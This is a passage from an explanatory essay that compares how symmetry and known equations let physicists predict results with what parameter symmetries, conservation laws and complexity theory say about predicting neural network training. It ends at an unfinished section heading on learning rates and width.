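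Physicists have to measure the charge q, because the symmetry does not determine its value. The symmetry also permits more complicated interactions, which physicists exclude by separately requiring that the theory need only a few measured constants. For electromagnetism, the symmetry argument came after the equations, which James Clerk Maxwell had in the 1860s. The method proved useful after 1954, when Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills extended it to larger symmetries. The present theories of the weak and strong forces both have the form they described, although physicists needed many experiments to find out which symmetries to use.

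Gravity is the most restricted case. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock asked what could stand on the left-hand side of Einstein's field equations. He assumed that it contains only the metric and its first and second derivatives, keeps its form in all coordinates, and guarantees the conservation of energy and momentum. With three dimensions of space and one of time, the only possibility is

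a(Gᵢₘ − ½gᵢₘG) + bgᵢₘ

where gᵢₘ is the metric, Gᵢₘ is the Ricci tensor from Einstein's last paper of November 1915, and G is a single number that summarises Gᵢₘ. With b = 0, this gives Einstein's equations of 1915. Newton's constant of gravity fixes a. The other number, b, is the cosmological constant, which Einstein added in 1917 and which astronomers estimated in the late 1990s from the accelerating expansion of the universe. In five or more dimensions further terms are possible.

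The theorem leaves only two numbers free, but it helps only someone who already accepts its assumptions. It doesn't apply to Nordström's 1913 theory, for example, which describes gravity with one quantity instead of the metric's ten. Einstein could not have used the theorem, because Lovelock proved it 56 years after Einstein published his field equations.

### Nine particles and a gap

Physicists can also use symmetry to predict a particle. In 1961 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently sorted particles that feel the strong force into families, using a symmetry called SU(3). By the summer of 1962 experimenters knew of nine short-lived particles that fitted a family of ten. These particles differed in strangeness, a number that the strong force conserves.

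| Group | Particles | Strangeness | Mass (MeV) | Step from the group above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 4 | 0 | 1,232 | |
| Sigma-star | 3 | −1 | 1,385 | 153 |
| Xi-star | 2 | −2 | 1,533 | 148 |
| Omega-minus | 1 | −3 | about 1,680 (predicted) | about 150 |

If the symmetry were exact, all ten masses would be equal. Gell-Mann and Susumu Okubo assumed that nature breaks it in the simplest way, which for this family means equal steps in mass. This put the mass of the missing particle, the omega-minus, near 1,680 MeV (million electronvolts), and its charge had to be negative. The strong force conserves both strangeness and the number of baryons, the class of heavy particles that includes the proton and all ten members of this family. Any set of other particles with the same strangeness and number of baryons has a total mass of at least 1,800 MeV, so the omega-minus was too light to decay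 through the strong force and would live long enough to leave a visible track.

Experimenters at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York took about 100,000 bubble-chamber photographs and found the particle early in 1964. They measured its mass as 1,686 ± 12 MeV, and later measurements give 1,672 MeV. Unlike Anderson when he found the positron, they knew from theory what to look for and how to recognise it.

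However, physicists inferred the symmetry itself, SU(3), from data rather than deriving it from a principle. It also allows a family of 27 particles, which they dismissed because experiments had not found some of its members. Quarks later explained the pattern, since each step down the table replaces a light quark with a strange quark, which is about 150 MeV heavier. The symmetry that led to the prediction was an approximate by-product of quarks, which nobody knew about at the time.

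### A symmetry that physicists wrongly assumed

Until 1956 nearly all physicists assumed that the laws of nature are the same in a mirror. This symmetry, called parity, had held in every test of the electromagnetic and strong forces. But physicists were puzzled by two particles that had the same mass and lifetime but decayed differently, one into two pions and the other into three. If parity held, they could not be the same particle.

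Tsung-Dao Lee and Yang reviewed the published experiments on the weak force, which causes these decays, and found that none had tested parity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up its spinning nuclei with a magnetic field. In a mirror perpendicular to the axis of spin, a nucleus still turns the same way, but an electron that flies upwards appears to fly downwards. If the laws were the same in the mirror, equal numbers of electrons would have to fly up and down, and Pauli had been ready to bet a large sum that they would. Wu's team found that more electrons came out opposite to the direction of the spin.

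Physicists had assumed that parity symmetry, which was well tested for other forces, also held for the weak force, where nobody had tested it. No calculation could have exposed the mistake, because theories with and without parity symmetry are equally consistent.

### Different weights, same function

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a parameter symmetry as a transformation of a network's parameters that leaves the loss unchanged. The best-known symmetries also leave the output unchanged for every input.

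Neural networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for 10 units and about 10¹⁵⁸ for 100.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit with one input x, an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a contributes a·ReLU(wx). Multiplying w by any positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged. Batch normalisation, a step in many image classifiers, subtracts the average of a unit's values over a batch of examples and divides by their spread. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by ten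 then leaves the result unchanged without any adjustment to the outgoing weights, because the spread also grows tenfold.

Transformers, the usual design for language models, have larger symmetries. Their attention layers calculate how much each word should draw on every other word by comparing a "query" from one word with a "key" from another. The weights behind queries and keys affect the result only through the product of two matrices, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the result unchanged. If queries and keys have 128 numbers each, this gives 128² = 16,384 independent directions in which the weights can change without effect. An attention layer usually has several such parts, called heads, and reordering them has no effect either.

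Researchers use these symmetries to merge models. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x, and another has the same two units in the opposite order. The incoming weights are (1, −1) in the first network and (−1, 1) in the second. Their average is (0, 0), so the merged network outputs zero for every input. If we reorder the second network's units before averaging, the merged network still computes the absolute value of x. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues used this idea to merge separately trained image classifiers, and with wide enough networks the merged model was about as good as the originals. Zhao and colleagues also describe using symmetries to compress models and to make it easier to search through possible weights.

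Knowing that different weights can compute the same function is enough to merge and compress networks, but predicting the outcome of training requires knowing which function the network will learn.

### What training keeps constant

The rescaling symmetry does constrain how the weights of a ReLU unit change. Write g_a and g_w for the slopes of the loss with respect to a and w. Increasing a by a small percentage changes the output exactly as much as increasing w by the same percentage, so

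a·g_a = w·g_w

This plays the same part as the equation for the spring. Now imagine training in infinitely small steps, which researchers call gradient flow. The weights then change at the rates da/dt = −g_a and dw/dt = −g_w, and

d(a² − w²)/dt = −2(a·g_a − w·g_w) = 0

So a² − w² keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data are. Real training takes steps of size η, the learning rate. After one step the new value is

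(a − ηg_a)² − (w − ηg_w)² = a² − w² + η²(g_a² − g_w²)

The terms in η cancel, leaving only a small term in η². For example, if a = 2, w = 1, x = 1, the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, then the output is 2, so g_a = 1 and g_w = 2. With η = 0.1, one step changes the weights to 1.9 and 0.8, and a² − w² falls from 3 to 2.97. Ten steps with η = 0.01 would lower it by only about 0.002.

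The parallel with Noether's theorem is incomplete. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every conservation law of gradient flow implies a symmetry, at least locally, but a symmetry need not imply a conservation law. Its example is a two-layer network without ReLU, with four weights in each layer. The network has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conserved quantities, because one of the symmetries, a rotation, adds none. In mechanics, rotational symmetry gives conservation of angular momentum, but gradient flow has no momentum.

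### Measuring the drift

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) tested such laws on VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 14 million weights in its convolutional layers alone. The team trained it with a learning rate of 0.1 and with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. These settings break the conservation laws, but the team derived equations for how the otherwise conserved quantities should change, and the measurements matched the equations almost perfectly. In one version of the network, the equations covered 12,751 combinations of weights.

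Only some of these equations make predictions before training. In the final layer, certain sums of weights shrink exponentially at a rate that depends only on the weight decay, so the researchers could have computed their curves in advance. The equations for the other quantities include the sizes of the gradients, which the researchers measured during training.

Later work extends the laws to newer designs. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, derive conserved quantities for convolutional and attention layers and check them on a ResNet-18 image classifier and a small transformer. Over 50 training steps of the classifier, the drift in these quantities grew with the square of the learning rate, as the formula for one step suggests. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, finds that over longer runs the total drift grows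 with the learning rate raised to a power between about 1.1 and 1.6. Larger steps reduce the error sooner, so the gradients become small after fewer steps.

When the learning rate η is large enough, the weights begin to oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) works out the simplest case, in which training has to make the product of two weights equal a target y. The oscillations push the difference between the weights' squares towards zero, and the difference stops changing when the oscillations end. Here too, a simple calculation gives a limit before anyone runs the training. At any stable solution, the size of the difference is at most 2√(1/η² − y²), which is about 3.5 for η = 0.5 and y = 1, however large the difference was at the start.

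The choice of update rule may matter more than step size. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar rule, which scales the step for each parameter separately. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for conserved quantities under a simplified version of Adam and found none for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except in a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output.

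### How much do the conserved quantities decide?

A conserved quantity does not itself say what a network has learned, but it can affect which function the network learns. Consider two ReLU units with separate inputs, whose outputs are added:

f = a₁·ReLU(w₁x₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x₂)

The only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 1. All the weights are positive, so only the products p₁ = a₁w₁ and p₂ = a₂w₂ affect the output, and training succeeds once they add up to 1. Start with p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02. Under gradient flow each product grows at a rate proportional to

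a² + w² = √((a² − w²)² + 4p²)

If a² − w² = 0 for both units, each product grows in proportion to its own size. The second stays twice as large as the first, so the products end at about 0.33 and 0.67. If a² − w² = 3 for both, the products grow at nearly the same speed and end at about 0.49 and 0.51. The two networks computed the same function at the start and were trained on the same data, but for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, after training one outputs 0.33 and the other 0.49.

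Normalisation has a similar effect. If it makes the output independent of some weights' scale, doubling those weights leaves the loss unchanged but halves its gradient. A step at the same learning rate then turns the weights through about a quarter of the angle. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) makes the general point that the loss can have a symmetry that the learning process lacks. Two sets of weights that compute the same function may therefore learn at different speeds.

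Parameter symmetries constrain training, but far less tightly than symmetry constrains the laws of physics. A two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has two million weights. It has 1,000 conserved quantities, one per hidden unit, and Marcotte and colleagues report that, apart from degenerate cases, no other independent quantity is conserved for every dataset. This leaves 1,999,000 directions in which the weights can move, and the data determine where they go. Lovelock's theorem, by comparison, leaves only two numbers undetermined. Physicists also use symmetry to find unknown laws, whereas AI researchers wrote the equations of training and want to predict the results.

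### Building in the symmetries of a task

The closer counterpart to symmetry in physics is a symmetry of the task. When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Researchers can design a network whose predictions behave this way whatever its weights are, which is called an equivariant network. Once it has learned the forces for one orientation, it gives the matching forces for all the others. The usual alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples.

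Many researchers expected built-in symmetry to matter less as data and compute grew, because a large network could learn the symmetry in training. Results from image classifiers seemed to support this. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) compares 410 classifiers and finds that more data, larger models and better training increased their symmetry more than a design change made for that purpose. In 2024 Google DeepMind dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2 from AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later models that do the same, and explains that data augmentation takes simpler code and less compute than building in the symmetry.

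Controlled comparisons are more favorable to built-in symmetry. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared standard and equivariant transformers trained to predict how solid objects move and collide, using 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run. The equivariant transformer had lower error at every operation count, by a similar factor each time. It also needed less data, although the standard transformer could close that gap with data augmentation and enough passes through the examples. The operation counts are theoretical, and two models with the same count could differ in actual training time by up to a factor of ten.

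Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect in networks that predict the forces between atoms. The more fully a design represented rotations, the faster its error fell with additional compute, so its advantage over other designs grew with scale. This held whether they measured compute in operations or in hours of training. Adding a loss term that penalises violations of rotational symmetry did not give the same benefit.

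Other results are less favourable. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a transformer that learns rotation symmetry from an added loss term and performs about as well as leading models. The term acts on the network's internal representation rather than its predictions, which may be why it worked better. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that equivariant networks can be hard to train at scale, that some studies suggest exact symmetry limits them as data grow, and that researchers still need more systematic comparisons.

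Part of the difference may come from how people use the trained network. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), small equivariant networks solved a task with 12 rotations from 400 examples, while networks trained on rotated copies failed with as few as three rotations. The gap disappeared when both kinds averaged their answers over rotated versions of each input. Without such averaging, even large models can learn symmetry poorly. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports scores of mostly 1.000 on a test of rotation symmetry for models with the symmetry built in, and near 0.000 for models that have to learn it. Some models with built-in rotation symmetry still have to learn mirror symmetry. Some of these learned it almost perfectly and others failed, and the amount of training data alone did not predict which.

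Building in symmetry seems worthwhile when the task has an exact symmetry and the design runs efficiently. But the largest compute budget in Brehmer and colleagues' study was about a million times smaller than those of large language models, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used networks that fit on a single chip. These experiments don't yet show whether the advantage lasts at the largest scales.

Researchers can also assume a symmetry that does not hold, as physicists did with parity. A network that gives the same answer however an image is rotated cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. Gravity also makes one direction different from the others, so Brehmer and colleagues had to give the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotate it along with the scene.

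Language has far fewer symmetries to build into a network. A transformer has a modest one, since it uses the same weights at every position in a text, but nobody knows of a transformation of sentences as exact and useful as rotating a molecule. Simon and colleagues say that researchers can inspect every training example but have not yet found a simple way to describe the distributions of training data.

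## If the equations of neural network training are known, why not calculate the result?

In April 1929, a year after publishing his equation for the electron, Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now completely knew the laws behind much of physics and all of chemistry. The remaining difficulty, he wrote in a passage reproduced by the University of Rochester, was that applying the laws exactly "leads to equations much too complicated to be soluble". He recommended looking for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms without too much computation. Similarly, AI researchers know the update rule exactly and can read every weight, but they normally have to train a network to find out what it will learn.

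### Why exact solutions are out of reach

An electron's spin has two basic states, up and down. To describe the spins of two electrons together, quantum theory needs a number for each combination: up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. For n two-state particles it needs 2ⁿ numbers, because the state of each particle can depend on the states of all the others. At the usual precision, each number takes 16 bytes. The state of 32 particles then takes 69 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good workstation, but the state of 50 particles takes about 18 petabytes. Describing 300 particles would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

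*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full simulation of a quantum computer with 50 two-state particles. Even 16,384 of the supercomputer's processors had only an eighth of the memory needed to store each number in 16 bytes, so the researchers used 2 bytes and accepted some loss of precision. Other methods can handle more particles, but only when the particles are nearly independent or the problem has some other special structure.

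A faster computer does not remove the difficulty. Around 1999 Alexei Kitaev proved that finding the lowest energy of a quantum system is, in general, as hard as any problem whose solution a quantum computer can quickly check. Even a quantum computer, then, probably can't find the lowest energy quickly for every system. But the theorem is about the hardest cases, and many real atoms and molecules are much easier.

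Helium, which has two electrons, shows how physicists make progress without an exact solution. If the electrons ignored each other, the atom's energy would be −108.8 electronvolts (eV), but the measured value is −79.0. A simple improvement is to suppose that each electron partly screens the nucleus from the other, so that each moves as if the nuclear charge were Z instead of 2. The energy is then

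E = 27.2 × (Z² − 27Z/8) eV

No guess of this kind can give an energy below the true one, so the best Z is the one that makes E lowest, Z = 27/16, which gives −77.5 eV. The error is 2%, or 1.5 eV. That is about the strength of a weak chemical bond, so a chemist would need a more accurate energy. In 1929, the year of Dirac's remark, Egil Hylleraas also let the guess depend on the distance between the electrons and came within a few hundredths of an electronvolt of the true energy.

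For larger molecules, chemists mostly use density functional theory, which replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines the lowest energy. The basic laws are known, but nobody has a usable exact formula for calculating that energy from the density, so chemists still need measurements to help decide which approximate formulas to trust.

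### The mass of the proton

By 1973 physicists had the equations of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. At high energies the force is weak, so theorists can start from particles that don't interact and add smaller and smaller corrections. Inside a proton the force is so strong that the corrections don't get smaller. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. A computer can then generate many random arrangements of the field on the grid, with probabilities that follow from the equations, and average over them.

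For years physicists lacked the computing power to include the quarks that briefly appear and vanish inside the proton, so they left them out. *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (Dürr, Fodor and colleagues, 2009) reports that a thorough calculation without these quarks took almost 20 years and came within about 10% of typical measured masses. The team's own calculation, first published in 2008, included them and ran partly on Blue Gene supercomputers. It used three grids, with points 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 femtometres apart (a proton is a little under 2 femtometres wide), and extrapolated to a spacing of zero. Simulating quarks as light as the real ones required too much computation, so the team used heavier ones and extrapolated to the real masses.

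The calculation needed three inputs: one mass for the two lightest quarks, one for the strange quark, and the strength of the force. Dürr and colleagues fixed these from the measured masses of three other particles. They calculated an average mass for the proton and neutron of 0.936 GeV, with an error of about 0.033 GeV. The measured value is 0.939 GeV. When they used the omega-minus particle to set the scale instead of one of the original three, they got 0.953 GeV, which also agrees with the measured value within the errors.

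This was accommodation, because physicists already knew the proton's mass. *Light Hadron Masses from Lattice QCD* (2012) traces the first rough value to the nineteenth century. The agreement is still strong evidence for the theory, since nobody adjusted an input to fit the proton. But the calculation came 35 years after the equations and had an error of about 3.5%, when experimenters already knew the mass to better than one part in a million. Measurement was a far better way to find the mass.

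### When the prediction moved

Like the electron, its heavier relative the muon acts as a tiny magnet. Dirac's equation gives the strength of this magnet as g = 2. Particles that briefly appear around the muon make it slightly stronger, and physicists describe the excess by a = (g − 2)/2. In 1948 Julian Schwinger published the largest correction:

a = α/2π ≈ 0.0011614

where α, about 1/137, is the strength of electromagnetism. This single term gives 99.6% of the measured value. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, add up all the known contributions, here in units of 10⁻¹¹:

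| Contribution | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong force, main part | 7,045 | 61 |
| Strong force, smaller part | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Predicted total | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measured | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The strong force contributes only 0.006% of the total but nearly all of the uncertainty.

Experimenters measure a by sending muons around a ring in a magnetic field. The muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to a. At Fermilab, the difference was about 229,000 turns a second. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value above the prediction, and Fermilab's first result, in 2021, increased the discrepancy to 4.2 standard deviations. Many physicists hoped that undiscovered particles were responsible.

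The 2020 prediction they were using relied partly on experimental data. Theorists could not yet calculate the main part of the strong-force contribution precisely enough, so they derived it from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks. This gave 6,931 ± 40. Then the group that had calculated the proton's mass, with some changes in membership, computed the same part on a grid and got a larger value. This brought the prediction to within about two standard deviations of experiment, according to *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026). Earlier grid calculations had been too imprecise to show whether anything was wrong.

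Other groups confirmed the larger value. A new collision experiment, CMD-3, disagreed with the older ones, and no one found a good reason to discard any of the results. In 2025 Aliberti and colleagues therefore switched to the average of the grid calculations, 7,132 ± 61. The table's 7,045 includes some smaller corrections. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) compares the two estimates. The increase of 201 is five times the uncertainty theorists gave in 2020.

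Fermilab's final result, also from 2025, is precise to 127 parts per billion. The world average that includes it is 38 ± 63 above the new prediction, so the discrepancy has gone. In the most precise grid calculation up to 2024, the group multiplied its data by random numbers that were kept secret until the analysis was finished, so nobody could steer the result towards the measured value. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) report a newer version in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*. It also uses collision data where the collision experiments agree, and its result differs from the measured value by 0.5 standard deviations.

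Physicists still don't know why the collision experiments disagree. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) calculates one of the smaller corrections and finds it 4.6 standard deviations away from the value based on the older collision data. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) calls for this conflict to be explained before treating the agreement between theory and experiment as firm. The equations had been known since the 1970s, yet for several years physicists could not tell whether measurements of the muon contradicted them.

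### A training run is already the calculation

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an output, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. To find the gradient it works backwards through the network. It uses two operations per weight to pass the error to the previous layer and two more to find the slope for the weight itself. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is roughly

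C = 6ND

This leaves out smaller computations, such as comparing words with one another in the attention layers. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would train it in three and a half days. With 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as much text, the same chip would need 95 years, which is why companies use thousands of chips at once.

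A theorist who calculated the final weights from the update rule would be running the experiment itself, because they would start with the same random weights, feed in the same text in the same order, and carry out the same 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Physicists can check a calculated proton mass against a real proton, and a simulated merger of black holes against a signal from space, but there is nothing outside the computer to check a training run against. Two runs with identical settings can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, but such differences are not evidence about whether the update rule is right.

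AI theorists are in one way better placed than Dirac was. An exact calculation for 50 quantum particles can take enormously more resources than letting the particles interact, whereas an exact calculation of a training run takes the same compute as the run. To save compute, a theorist needs a way to get the result, or the part of it that matters, without going through all the steps.

Such shortcuts exist for very simple cases. In the earlier one-parameter example, with the loss (θ − 3)², each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2η, so after t steps

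θₜ = 3 + (θ₀ − 3)(1 − 2η)ᵗ

When gradient descent minimizes the loss (θ − 3)², the parameter after t steps is θₜ = 3 + (θ₀ − 3)(1 − 2η)ᵗ, where η is the learning rate. With θ₀ = 1 and η = 0.1, this formula puts the parameter about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ from 3 after 100 steps, without calculating the steps in between. It works because the slope is proportional to the distance from 3, so every step multiplies that distance by the same factor. Even a two-layer network multiplies weights together, so the slope for each weight depends on the others, and the steps no longer combine into a simple power.

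### How hard is training in theory?

Computer scientists have proved that finding the best weights can be extremely hard. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, all of which output only 0 or 1. They showed that deciding whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that this theorem is about the worst case, so many individual cases may still be easy.

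For networks whose units can output any real number, the problem is probably harder still. Fitting an example with two weights a and w in sequence can mean solving an equation like aw = 1, and a larger network can combine many such equations. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that training is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

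They chose their network designs to be difficult, but Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved the same for an ordinary network with two inputs, two outputs and one layer of ReLU units. Some sets of whole-number examples can only be fitted exactly with irrational weights, which a computer cannot store as ordinary decimals. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), there might be no algorithm at all for certain other activation functions. Choosing the design can be hard too. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest network of that type for a task is NP-hard, even with a single input.

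In practice, though, developers successfully train networks with billions of weights. The theorems allow this for several reasons:

- Developers don't need the best weights, only good ones. Abrahamsen and colleagues did not know whether getting close to the best is also hard.
- A two-layer ReLU network with more hidden units than examples can always fit the examples exactly, unless two of them contradict each other.
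- The theorems concern the error on the training examples, whereas developers mostly care about new ones.

Bertschinger and colleagues also mention the art gallery problem, which asks where to place guards so that they can see every point in a building. This problem belongs to the same class as network training, yet programs written to solve it work well in practice.

These theorems concern whether good weights exist and how to find them, but a theorist of training wants to know which weights the update rule will reach, good or bad. Running the rule always answers that. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) is more relevant, because it shows that gradient descent on a suitably prepared network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A general shortcut to the end of training would therefore also be a shortcut to the end of all those algorithms. This is probably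 impossible, because computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems a computer can solve in a given time cannot be solved in much less. But the proof about networks uses specially chosen starting weights, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for networks that start from random weights and learn from ordinary text.

### The data are part of the equations

Dirac's equation contains the electron's mass and charge, and Dürr and colleagues needed three inputs to calculate the proton's mass. The update rule can be written just as briefly, but its loss L is an average over the training examples, so every example is part of the equation. With the same rule and starting weights, a network can learn French or chess, depending on the data.

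Sometimes a theorist can summarise the data. Suppose a model predicts y as θx, and the loss is half the average squared error. The gradient is

θ⟨x²⟩ − ⟨xy⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over all the examples. A million examples affect training only through two numbers, and anyone who knows those numbers can calculate every step. Now let the model predict y as ReLU(x − θ) instead. Only examples with x greater than θ affect the gradient, and which ones these are changes as θ changes, so two fixed averages are no longer enough. A deep network has many layers of such units.

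Simon and colleagues therefore see complexity as the main obstacle to a theory. Nobody can yet replace a large collection of text with a short list of averages. Physics has similar problems, such as weather forecasting, where the equations for the motion of air are good but forecasters need constant observations to know what to put into them. The famous theory-first predictions were easier in this respect because they were about systems that a few numbers could describe, such as a planet orbiting the sun or a single electron.

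### Laws for averages

Simon and colleagues reply that physicists often deal with complexity by not following the details. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody could track them all. But the pressure p depends only on an average:

p = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V

Here N is the number of molecules, m the mass of each, v its speed and V the volume. The random motions cancel so well that the pressure varies by only a few parts in 10¹² from one moment to the next. A theory of deep learning could likewise predict the loss, or some other overall quantity, without predicting each weight. Simon and colleagues want such a theory to describe typical cases rather than guarantee results for the worst ones, so the hardness theorems are not a serious objection.

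The analogy with a gas works well for the loss, because the loss is itself an average over many examples. It is less convincing for what a network has learned, which depends on the particular values of its weights. Molecules of the same gas, by contrast, are interchangeable, and their collisions soon erase the effects of where each one started. A theory could therefore predict the loss correctly without predicting whether a model can do arithmetic.

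Physicists also needed measurements to find the laws for averages. Robert Boyle published his law, that the pressure of a gas doubles when its volume is halved, in 1662, after measuring both. Physicists did not explain it satisfactorily in terms of molecules until about two centuries later. Simon and colleagues compare simple regularities in deep learning to the laws of Boyle, Kepler, Hooke and Ohm, all of which depended on measurements. Boyle's law still saved later experimenters a lot of work, because they could calculate the pressure at volumes they had never tried. A law fitted to small training runs could similarly spare researchers large ones, if it still holds at the larger size.

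## What has deep learning theory predicted before the experiment was run?

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a scientific theory of neural network training, which they call learning mechanics, is forming. They want it to start from the update rule, predict numbers that experimenters can check, and eventually remove much of the trial and error in choosing hyperparameters. To judge whether such a theory could replace experiments, we need to know which results theorists derived before anyone had seen them, though a theory that only explained known results could still be useful. The table lists the group's five kinds of evidence and the order in which the main results came.

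| Kind of evidence | Main example | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | Deep linear networks | Derivation, for the simplified network |
| Limits in which large networks become simpler | Infinitely wide networks | Derivation |
| Simple laws for overall quantities | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Observation |
| Rules that separate the effects of different hyperparameters | Learning rates that carry over from narrow to wide networks | Derivation, with important parts found by experiment |
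| Behaviour that very different networks share | Image generators of different designs that make nearly the same picture from the same random noise | Observation |

### A limit that ruled nothing out

Classical learning theory asks how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose a researcher chooses among M possible models using n examples. With high probability, the error rate on new examples is higher than the training error by at most about

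√(ln M / 2n)

This leaves out a small term for how certain the researcher wants to be. A network with 100 parameters of 32 bits each can take 2³²⁰⁰ forms, so with 50,000 examples the limit is about 0.15, or 15 percentage points. With a million parameters the limit is about 1,500 percentage points, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 training images random labels, and standard image classifiers still learned every label, so these networks could memorise their training data. When the labels were correct, the same kinds of network also classified most new images correctly, which classical theory gave no reason to expect.

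The theorem behind the limit is still true, since it only bounds the worst case. But a researcher who relied on it to choose a network's size would have chosen one far too small. Physicists' upper limit on the Higgs boson's mass was more useful. It was eight times the actual mass, but they could still use it to decide how powerful a collider to build.

### Networks simple enough to solve

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them. It can only compute linear functions of its input, so it can't learn the absolute value of x, for example. But its weights still multiply one another, so its training resembles that of ordinary networks.

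In the smallest case, two weights in sequence have to multiply to a target s. If they start equal and training takes infinitely small steps, their product p obeys

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

which has the exact solution

p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where p₀ is the starting value. The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the target. Suppose the data contain two independent patterns with strengths 3 and 1, and both products start at 0.001. The stronger pattern is half learned at time 1.3, when the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its target. The weaker one is half learned at time 3.5.

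Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved larger networks of this kind in 2014, for convenient starting weights and simplified inputs. They found that the networks learn patterns one after another, strongest first. Researchers had already seen the loss of ordinary networks stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, so the result partly explained something known. But it came before the 2019 experiments that Simon and colleagues cite for a similar order in ordinary networks, which often learn simple functions before complex ones. It predicted a general tendency and no numbers for those networks.

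Theorists also simplify networks by making them infinitely wide. In 2018 they calculated that a very wide network can learn its training data while its weights hardly move. With n hidden units, the weights leading to the output usually start at about 1/√n in size. If each incoming weight moves by 1/√n in the helpful direction, the output changes by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n, which is 1. With 10,000 units, each weight needs to move only 0.01. Experiments confirmed this "lazy" training and showed that even a 200-unit network trains lazily if its output is multiplied by a large enough number.

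Lazy training is a good example of a phenomenon theorists found on paper. In lazy training, the hidden units barely change what they respond to, so the network doesn't learn new features of the data. Learning features is much of what makes neural networks useful, and theories based on lazy training often overestimate how many examples an ordinary network needs.

### How the learning rate should change with width

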